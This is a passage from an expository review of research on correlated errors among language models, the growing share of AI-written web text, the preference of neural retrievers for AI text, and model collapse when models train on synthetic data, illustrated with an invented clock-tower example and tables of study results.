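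Suppose events happen half the time, and two forecasters independently choose random probabilities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated. A high correlation between forecasting errors can therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted. Averaging forecasts won't remove that shared error, but the error isn't evidence that the models reason alike. Comparing the error correlations of models and people is fair only if both are calculated the same way on comparable questions.

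### Why models make the same mistakes

Models might share errors because they learned from similar text, have similar architectures, went through similar post-training, or learned from one another's output. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one of these respects, but the studies above compare finished models, which usually differ in several.

A common developer is the easiest of these links to check, and it makes a surprisingly small difference.

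| Measurement | Error correlation, same family or developer | Different families or developers |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies, had the most correlated errors of any pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel's effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

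Kim and colleagues found that, among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. But models that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so comparing them can't show how much a fundamentally different design would reduce shared errors.

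Most of the correlation must therefore come from something that models of different companies have in common, or from the questions. Similar training text is a plausible cause. If models had large gaps in the same areas of knowledge, their answers to questions that need the same knowledge should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this pattern in 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal pattern remained. This result counts against large shared gaps, but models could still share thousands of unrelated false beliefs, each learned from a different widely copied page.

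Later training could make models more alike by rewarding the same kinds of answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's answers vary less than the text it learned from, and that training on human ratings reduces that variety further. Because this result concerns variety within one model, it would explain errors shared between models only if different developers' ratings favor the same kinds of answer, which is plausible but unproven.

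How a question is asked can also make errors coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the second-largest pattern in the judges' errors separated judges that compared two responses from judges that scored responses on a scale. When every model on a panel receives the same instructions, the models share this source of error. Answering style is unlikely to explain all of the correlation, though, because Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes, which bypass the written answer, were at least as correlated as errors in the models' text (0.28 against 0.25).

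Training a model on another model's output could pass on the other's mistakes directly, but outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model might have been trained on the other's answers, or both might contain the same component. Someone who picked these two models for a panel because they came from different companies would, in effect, have had only one independent judge.

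## AI-written text on the web and in search results

Someone who doubts an answer from a panel of similar models can check it on the web. The check is less informative if similar models helped write the pages, and readers usually can't tell whether a model was involved.

### How much of the web contains AI text

Recent estimates of how much of the web is AI-written range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of all pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the open web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses only the English pages in the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues,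 2026) samples pages that were new to another archive, the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counts only newly published articles.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | AI-written or substantially AI-edited | 10% |
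| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | AI-written or substantially AI-edited | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |

All of these figures are far below the 90% that Europol, the European police agency, projected for 2026 in a 2022 report, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

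Much of the difference between the rows comes from the age of the pages. Estimates for the whole web include pages unchanged since 2015, which can't contain a chatbot's words. Estimates for new pages exclude them and so are higher. The two figures of 35% describe different years and different pages, so one doesn't confirm the other. Only 10 to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center's samples carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset.

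The AI share of new pages can stay level while the AI share of all pages keeps rising. Graphite found that AI-generated articles reached 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have stayed near 50% since early 2025. If site owners replaced a quarter of all pages every year, and half of the replacements were AI text, the AI share of the whole web would rise from zero to 12.5% after one year, 22% after two and 29% after three.

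In that example, growth slows from year to year. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. If both they and Graphite are right, the extra growth probably comes from non-article pages, such as shop and business pages, from rewritten old pages, or from faster turnover of pages.

The share also varies by language. Visokay and colleagues put it at 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for pages with no English. Their figure for English pages is about three times Pew's, although both groups used the same archive, one month apart, and the same main detector. A detector is a program that estimates from a text's style whether a language model wrote it.

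Part of the gap comes from how the two groups handled the detector's mistakes. If a share $p$ of pages contains AI text, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those pages and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the others, the share it flags is

$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a} .$$

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate $a$ from pages archived before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a false alarm, and the catch rate $s$ from collections of text known to be AI-generated. The correction can be large. Their main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a test of languages other than English. At that rate, and with no false alarms, it would flag about 6% of pages if 17% contained AI text.

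Pew reported the flagged share without such a correction. Its detector wrongly flagged around 1% of old pages, and if it caught 72% of AI text, as it did for Visokay and colleagues in one English test, Pew's 10% would become about 13%, still far from 33%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices. Pew set a stricter cutoff for calling a page AI text, as its lower rate of false alarms shows. Visokay and colleagues also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Those pages and the ones with no usable text made up 42% of what the archive had copied. Nobody has yet shown how much each choice contributes. The uncertainty range that Visokay and colleagues give, 22.9 to 24.4%, doesn't account for the effect of their own choices and is much narrower than the difference between the studies.

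Detectors can share errors just as models do. Visokay and colleagues used a second detector on pages containing English and checked whether the two made independent mistakes. Among 1.77 million old pages, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their misses on AI text were less independent, with a correlation of 0.27 in one test. The researchers left out a third detector, from the same company as the first, because its misses overlapped even more with the first one's and they wanted to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Their final calculations also imply that the second detector could barely tell AI pages from other pages on the real web, so the estimate depends largely on one detector.

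Comparisons between kinds of site are probably more reliable than estimates of the overall share of AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important the linking sites are. About 11.6% of pages contained AI text on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, compared with 27.5% on the least central, which include small business and personal sites. The share was about 6% on American government and university sites and 29.5% on .com sites. Pew's figures are lower throughout but show the same order, with around 1% on government and university sites.

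These estimates measure the amount of AI text, not where a page's claims came from, so they are only a rough guide to how many pages repeat a model's mistakes. A dog-walking service that asks a chatbot to polish its price list publishes AI-edited text full of first-hand information. If a blogger gets a false date from a chatbot and writes about it in their own words, the page repeats a model's error that no detector will flag.

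### Whether the web has become less varied or less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues then studied how AI text has affected the web's content. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they estimated how much of the new text came from AI and measured several other properties of the pages. To measure variety, they turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average similarity between pairs of pages.

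Pages tended to be more similar to one another in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). The average similarity was 0.070 among AI pages, about 33% higher than the 0.053 among other pages. Both groups were still very diverse, since two pages with the same meaning score about 1 on this scale. The researchers found no significant correlation between AI text and factual errors (−0.19), similar writing styles (0.24) or the number of links to other sites (−0.12). Most of the American adults they surveyed believed that AI text was making online errors more frequent and writing styles more uniform.

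A correlation across months cannot show that AI text caused a change. AI text became more common over the period, so any other steady trend would correlate with it, such as a growing share of marketing pages or a shift in what the Internet Archive collects. Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids this problem, but people may use AI mostly for certain kinds of page, such as product descriptions, that are similar whoever writes them.

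The result on accuracy is weak evidence either way. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, or about eight articles a month, so the estimated error rate for each month was very imprecise. With 33 months of data, an observed correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.16. This is evidence against a large rise in errors, but a small rise remains possible.

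Errors can become more correlated even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that ten pages answer each of 100 questions and that 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If no question has more than one wrong answer, a reader who compares pages will always find a correct majority. If all ten pages give the same wrong answer to each of five questions, the reader will find only agreement on those questions. The answers are 95% accurate in both cases, so researchers who check pages one at a time can't tell the cases apart.

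Texts that are worded differently can still come from the same source. A model can reword one news report in ten ways, and may drop the names of the people who supplied the facts.

### How one answer becomes ten sources

Search can concentrate scattered errors because it determines which pages a person or model sees. In an invented example, a false opening date for a town's clock tower spreads through search. The tower opened in 1878, and one long page about local history gives the right year.

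1. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, adds the local history page to an index, the collection of pages that a search engine can search. Anything that the crawler can't reach, such as a paper record in the town hall, stays out.
2. Someone asks an AI assistant when the tower opened. The search system ranks the indexed pages by how well they seem to match the question. The history page comes twelfth, because it mentions the tower only once.
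3. The assistant's language model receives the text of the first five pages. None of them gives a date, so the model answers from what it learned in training, and gives the year as 1887.
4. Ten people who need a sentence about the tower ask the same assistant and publish what it tells them. They include a hotel owner, a tour guide and a travel blogger, and each one changes the wording.
5. The crawler adds the ten new pages to the index. They are short and entirely about the tower, so they rank near the top. The next model to receive the question, perhaps one from another company, reads five pages that all give 1887 and cites them as its sources.

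Suppose the first model is right about such dates 80% of the time, and that 1887 was initially as likely to be right as wrong. A reader who treats the ten pages as independent sources, each 80% accurate, will put the odds in favour of 1887 at about a million to one. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because the ten pages, like the followers of Goldman's guru, would have agreed with the model whether it was right or not.

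People copied one another's mistakes long before AI, as the invented name for the coati shows. Search makes the problem worse by pushing correct pages out of sight. The history page was twelfth before the ten new pages appeared and may now be twenty-second, where neither a hurried reader nor a model that receives only five pages will find it. The loop needs no bad intent, but people can also exploit it by planting false or self-serving claims for AI systems to find. (Developers may also train new models on the ten pages, which gives the false date another way to spread.)

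How often this happens depends on whether search systems favour AI text and how much of the text models write ends up back in the search index.

### Whether search systems prefer AI text

Older ranking methods such as BM25 score a page by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words. Many newer systems use neural retrievers, which turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and rank pages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Neural retrievers can therefore match a question with a page that uses different words.

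Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether search systems treat human and AI text alike. They had language models rewrite thousands of scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. A fair system would rank each version of a relevant document first about equally often. Neural retrievers tended to rank the AI version higher, and so did the more complex models that many search systems use to reorder the initial results. Dai and colleagues called this preference source bias.

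Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four neural retrievers, but showed that the preference is not built into the method. All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl then tested retrievers that had not yet been trained this way. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the human version of a relevant document came first, and the percentage for which the AI version did.

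| Retriever | Scientific abstracts, human version | Scientific abstracts, AI version | Wikipedia, human version | Wikipedia, AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before training on relevant passages | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before training on relevant passages | 5.3% | 20.3% | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after | 26.0% | 32.7% | 26.1% | 35.1% |

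Before this training, Contriever preferred human text on both tests, and E5 preferred AI text on one and human text on the other. Afterwards, both preferred AI text on both tests. Training a retriever on AI-written passages made this preference especially strong. If search companies train new retrievers on a web with more AI text, the preference could grow without anyone intending it.

Researchers disagree about what causes the preference. Wang, Dai and colleagues argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by measuring perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations. The results matched the retrievers' relevance judgments hardly more often than chance, which weakens the explanation.

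*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to the training examples. If passages marked as relevant tend to share surface features, such as a tidy, self-contained style, a retriever can learn to use those features as a shortcut for judging relevance. AI text often has the same style, so the retriever ranks it higher. This would explain the change that Xion and Nejdl observed after training, and suggests that better training examples could reduce the bias. Dai and colleagues had already reduced it by penalizing the preference during training.

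These experiments isolate the effect of style, but they don't show how AI text fares in a real search engine. Xion and Nejdl used AI versions written with Llama 2, a 2023 model. Commercial search engines also rank pages by which sites link to them and whether they look like spam. Google, for example, has a policy against mass-produced pages designed to manipulate its results.

In live search, however, AI-generated articles seem to do badly. About half of new articles are AI-generated, but a separate study by Graphite found that they made up only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and tended to rank lower than human-written ones. They made up 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. This comparison may exaggerate how badly they do, because search engines also return articles from before 2022, which people almost always wrote themselves. AI articles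 may also rank lower because they tend to appear on newer and less well-known sites. A ranking system could therefore prefer AI style, all else being equal, and still show mostly human text.

### Experiments with repeated loops

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole cycle. The researchers started with a collection of human-written documents and took 200 questions from each of four question sets. Five language models each wrote a document answering every question, and the researchers added these documents to the collection. The models then answered the questions again using search results from the enlarged collection, and the researchers added those answers too. The process continued for ten rounds.

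At first, the AI documents often improved the search results. On one set of trivia questions, BM25 placed a document with the correct answer among the top five results 82% of the time, up from 62.5% without AI text. After a single round, AI documents filled between 20% and 88% of the top five places, depending on the ranking method and the question set. BM25 was the least affected, as expected if neural methods are biased toward AI text. But the models wrote these documents specifically for the questions, so the documents may also have been more relevant.

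After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The design of the simulation explains much of this. Each round added five AI-written documents per question, so after ten rounds there were enough to fill the whole list with text written for that question, whereas most AI pages on the real web answer other questions.

On the two question sets that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last. But the models' answers stayed about as accurate.

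Both can be true because the questions split into two groups. In the early rounds, the top five results for a question that the models got wrong often included one or two documents with the correct answer. By the tenth round, the results almost never did, while nearly every search for a question that the models got right returned a correct answer. Few questions switched groups, and fewer than 1% did so in later rounds.

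A reader checking a wrong answer against the search results could have found a dissenting document in the first round but would usually have found none in the tenth. Someone who looked only at the accuracy of the answers would not have noticed this change. The questions had become like the easy and hard questions in the jury theorems, where consulting more sources only makes the reader more confident in the answer most of them already give.

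Chen and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out much of what happens on the web. In the main experiment, the language models never changed, and all their answers went into the collection. Nobody added new human text or removed a page after finding a mistake. Search engine operators also have reason to filter out repetitive pages, which make results less useful. The simulation therefore shows that a loop can make errors persist, but it doesn't measure how quickly that happens on the web.

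*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study by researchers at the South Korean internet company Naver, describes a process with two stages. AI text first crowds other sources out of search results, often with well-made pages that raise no suspicion. Low-quality or deliberately harmful pages then get in as well. In the study's experiments with harmful pages, BM25 let through about 19% of the harmful content, while ranking systems based on language models let through less. BM25 had given AI documents the least prominence in the *Spiral of Silence* simulation, so going back to older ranking methods would make AI text less prominent but let in more harmful pages.

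The effect can also appear with very few AI pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which models answer with the help of retrieved documents. When the models read articles based on their own earlier answers, their responses became much less varied. A single such article could be enough, because it had a disproportionate influence on the answer. It is still unclear whether existing or future safeguards can prevent this in practice.

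Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes experiments by Graphite with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Graphite asked the models questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is the best. It first gave them real pages that commercial AI search systems had found, then turned their answers into articles and supplied these as references in later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to recommend the same things.

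Questions like these have no correct answer, so the experiments show a loss of variety, not a rise in error. When a factual question has a settled answer, convergence can be what the user wants. Convergence is dangerous when the first answer was wrong, and the *Spiral of Silence* simulation is better evidence for that case. Graphite earns money by advising companies on how to appear in AI search, so it has an interest in the subject. A simulation that supplies the articles directly skips the step in which a search engine might have rejected them.

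If 18% of the articles that AI assistants cite are AI-generated, as Graphite's figures for live search suggest, and these are spread randomly across answers, an answer that cites five articles has a 63% chance of including at least one. But most of those articles may come from a different model, or from people who supplied the facts themselves and used AI only for the writing. No study has yet measured how often an assistant's answer relies on a claim that the same model made up earlier. Researchers would have to trace individual claims to their origin, which detectors of AI style cannot do.

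## Training new models on the output of old ones

The ten web pages that give the clock tower's opening date as 1887 can also mislead a model that never searches for the date, if a developer trains it on them. Researchers use "synthetic data" to mean text, images or labels produced by a model, as opposed to data from people or measurements of the world.

When models are trained on synthetic data, they may lose rare knowledge that earlier models had, and models from different developers may inherit the same errors. Most research concerns the first problem, usually called model collapse, in which accuracy or variety declines as each generation of models learns from the output of earlier ones. The second problem matters more to someone who combines several models' answers. If one model has lost a fact, the other models' answers can make up for it, but if the models share an error, their agreement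 makes the error look correct.

### How rare knowledge disappears

Suppose that one in every 1,000 documents mentions a certain fact, and that a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents picked at random. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37 .$$

In that case the model never learns the fact. If the next model trains only on documents this one writes, the fact can't come back except by chance.

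On average, the fact doesn't become rarer. It has a 37% chance of appearing in exactly one of the documents and a 26% chance of appearing in two or more, becoming more common than before. But once none of the documents in a sample contain the fact, it can't return. If every model writes 1,000 documents that reproduce the frequencies it learned, apart from chance, the fact is gone by the second sample in 53% of cases and by the tenth in 84%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if such a process goes on long enough, only one item survives. Each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share.

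A larger sample is less likely to miss the fact, but it can still miss rarer ones. A sample of 10,000 documents would almost never miss the fact, but it would have a 37% chance of missing a fact found in one of every 10,000 documents.

A similar calculation shows how a model can lose variety. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on. It uses maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the mean and variance that make the observed numbers most probable. This method measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is slightly smaller than the spread around the true mean. The fitted variance therefore averages 99% of the variance of the curve that produced the numbers. After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. Most runs lose more variance than that.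 Half keep less than about 13%, while a few with unusually large variances pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula so that the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance approaches zero with probability 1. The random errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

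The mean of the curve also moves. With the corrected formula, the expected squared distance between the hundredth curve's mean and the true mean equals the original variance, so all the numbers drawn from that curve share a bias.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

Both calculations describe sampling error, which shrinks as samples grow. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that remain even with unlimited data.

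One source of error is the limited range of distributions a model can represent. Someone who fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks will put a lot of probability in the gap between them, where there are few real examples. On its own, this error does not grow after the first generation, because a bell curve can match another bell curve exactly.

The training procedure can also contribute to collapse, because it may favour some solutions over better ones. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) show in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that a related flaw in how models generate data can cause collapse too. Diffusion models make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers usually stop just before the end, where the calculation becomes unstable, so a little noise remains. Even if each model learns its training data perfectly, this noise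 adds a slight blur to any blur already in the data.

If half of each generation's training data is fresh, the models approach a fixed mixture in which half the data has been blurred once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on. Fine detail fades much faster than the broad shape of the data. Stopping a little later with each generation can eventually prevent the blur from building up.

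### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into short blocks and had the model continue each one. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial collection, which was the same size as the original. They repeated the process for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

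The paper reports results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, performance worsened by what the paper calls "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

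Later models more often produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some text that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers suspected that repetitive text might be causing the decline, but penalising repetition made the decline worse and doubled the perplexity.

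The experiments showed that collapse can happen in a real language model. They are weaker evidence about whether it will happen in commercial models, because nobody filtered the output and, in the most damaging setting, each generation's text replaced all the text before it.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

New web pages mostly accumulate alongside old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes when developers keep the original data and all the synthetic data produced since.

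Suppose each generation of a model estimates an average. Let $Y_t$ be the estimate in generation $t$, and let $U_t$ be the sampling error of that generation's new batch of data, with variance $\sigma^2$. Each batch after the first comes from the previous model, so its average is $Y_{t-1}+U_t$. If the new batch replaces the old data, that average is the new estimate. The errors add up, so the estimate's variance after $t$ generations is $t\sigma^2$.

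If the new batch instead joins the $t-1$ earlier ones, whose average is $Y_{t-1}$, the new estimate is

$$Y_t = \frac{(t-1)Y_{t-1} + (Y_{t-1}+U_t)}{t} = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t} .$$

Each new error counts for less than the last, and the total variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2 .$$

The table compares five ways of using the data, with the first generation's error variance set to 1.

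| Training data in generation t | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | No limit on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch | 1 | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| t new synthetic batches, no old data | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows without limit |
| Original batch plus all synthetic batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Original batch only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fresh real batch added each time | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

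Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the limit of $\pi^2/6$ also holds for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other quantities. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had earlier shown that the error in linear regression grows in proportion to the number of generations if each batch replaces the last.

The second row of the table shows that the quantity of data does not explain the difference, since a growing supply of purely synthetic data slows the rise in error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the original batch as synthetic data accumulates limits the harm, but it doesn't make the synthetic data informative. The third row is still worse than the fourth, so in this example a developer would do better to discard the synthetic data.

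The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by OpenAI's models, so even the starting data was synthetic. The models' error rose with each generation when newly generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the earlier ones. Results were similar for models of molecular shapes.

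For images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. The models kept producing both men and women, but stopped producing minor features such as glasses.

### Whether one percent is enough to stop improvement

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They found that models can stop improving with more data even if only 1% of it is synthetic. Their simplest result is also about linear regression. With $n$ training examples, $d$ input quantities and a synthetic share $p$, the error is approximately

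$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the examples, and $c^2$ measures how much the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays constant if the synthetic share $p$ is fixed. A model trained on the mixture learns a relationship that lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the real one to the synthetic one, and squaring that distance gives $p^2c^2$.

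The error floor scales with the square of the synthetic share, so a small share is much less harmful than the headline suggests. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, the floor is 0.01 for a 10% share and 0.0001 for a 1% share. Sampling error alone exceeds the second floor until there are 10,000 examples per input quantity. A 1% share does eventually stop improvement, but possibly at an error too small for anyone to notice.

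The floor is also a shared bias, because every model trained on the same mixture moves in the same wrong direction.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small language models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement, and the researchers expected that improvement to stop eventually. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested one round of training at a much larger scale. Mixing natural text with synthetic rewordings of existing text did not make the models worse. Adding textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often made them worse, even when the mixture was mostly natural text.

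The formula plausibly explains this. A rewording keeps most of the facts in its source, so $c^2$ is small, but a textbook passage written from memory can contain anything the model gets wrong.

### Eight definitions of collapse

The two sets of results for linear regression are compatible, since the error levels off at a finite value in both. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error doesn't grow forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapse because more data no longer helps.

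*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, collapse is a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Under four others, it is a change in what a model produces: variety vanishes, whole clusters of examples disappear or merge, rare examples disappear, or examples unlike anything real appear. Under the last, it is a change in how much additional training data helps.

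Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In an experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a face-image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

The definition of collapse can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues first describe it as the loss of rare examples, followed by convergence to a distribution unlike the original. They then prove that, for bell curves, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because rare values are lost.

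Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete old data. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent support for this view. But Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare data seriously and consider falling diversity an existing problem.

### How much fresh data is enough

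Developers who collect new web pages get human and synthetic text mixed together, usually without labels. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) calculated what happens if a fixed share $\alpha$ of each new batch comes from the previous model and the rest is real. As long as $\alpha$ is at most one half, the variance of an estimated average falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, as it would with only real data. When $\alpha$ is above one half, the variance falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$. If 90% of the new data is synthetic, halving the variance takes 32 times as many generations instead of twice as many.

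Results can be worse when the task is to sort examples into two classes. Amin and colleagues prove that the standard approach, choosing the rule that best fits all the accumulated data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. This approach works like a majority vote, so when most labels come from the old model, the best-fitting rule may repeat that model's mistakes and make the real labels look like errors. Other learning methods can still find the correct rule whatever the share of synthetic labels, but the proof doesn't account for how much computation they would need.

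Most estimates of the AI share of the web are below one half, but that threshold comes from a simplified problem, so being below it doesn't show that the web is safe. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, describe one way accumulation can fail. Before fitting a model to thousands of variables, such as measurements of gene activity, researchers often discard those that seem irrelevant. Synthetic labels can change which variables seem relevant. If they push an important variable below irrelevant ones in the ranking, more data of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain, and the final model can't use the important variable once it has been discarded.

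When developers don't keep old synthetic data, the share of fresh data determines how long errors last. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that after $m$ generations, an error shrinks to about $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$ of its original size, where $\alpha$ now stands for the share of *fresh* data. With 10% fresh data, about 12% of an error remains after ten generations. If every generation adds an error of the same size, the total approaches about five times that size with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. These figures assume small errors and leave out constant factors. In a simulation of 20 generations, the data spread out severely with 10% fresh data, spread out moderately with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

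Protecting rare outcomes may take much more fresh human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability and depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is one in 1,000 and the model samples from its learned probabilities without adjusting them, the formula requires more than two million human examples for every synthetic one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a far lower ratio may work in practice. Still, it illustrates why enough fresh data to preserve a dataset's general shape may not preserve its rarest parts.

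Developers might not notice the loss if they look only at totals. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models on small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Odd images near the edge of the category had replaced them.

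Without fresh or retained data, the only protection against collapse is to keep enlarging the samples. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves for regression and bell curves that collapse happens in almost every individual chain, not only on average, unless the samples keep growing. The second row of the table shows that increasing sample size in proportion to the number of generations is too slow. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that samples must grow even faster if the fitting method is biased.

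### Models that learn from one another

The most important case for correlated errors is several models learning from one another, which a chain with one model per generation leaves out. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this case as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They say a model collapses if its error becomes much larger than the error from training on the same amount of real data.

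Under certain assumptions, whether a model collapses depends on where it and the models it learns from get their data. Suppose model A learns only from its own output, and model B learns from both A and a steady source of human data. A collapses because nothing corrects its errors. B collapses too, despite the human data, because A's growing errors keep reaching it. If A also learned from the human data, or from a third model that did, both would remain stable.

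Stability doesn't imply accuracy, though. A model that never changes counts as a stable source in this framework, so a network could avoid collapse while every other model in it learned the wrong year, 1887, from one old model.

Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vu and colleagues in which every model learned from all the others. Its results suggest that this mutual training can improve the models' performance while making their behaviour more alike, and therefore less independent.

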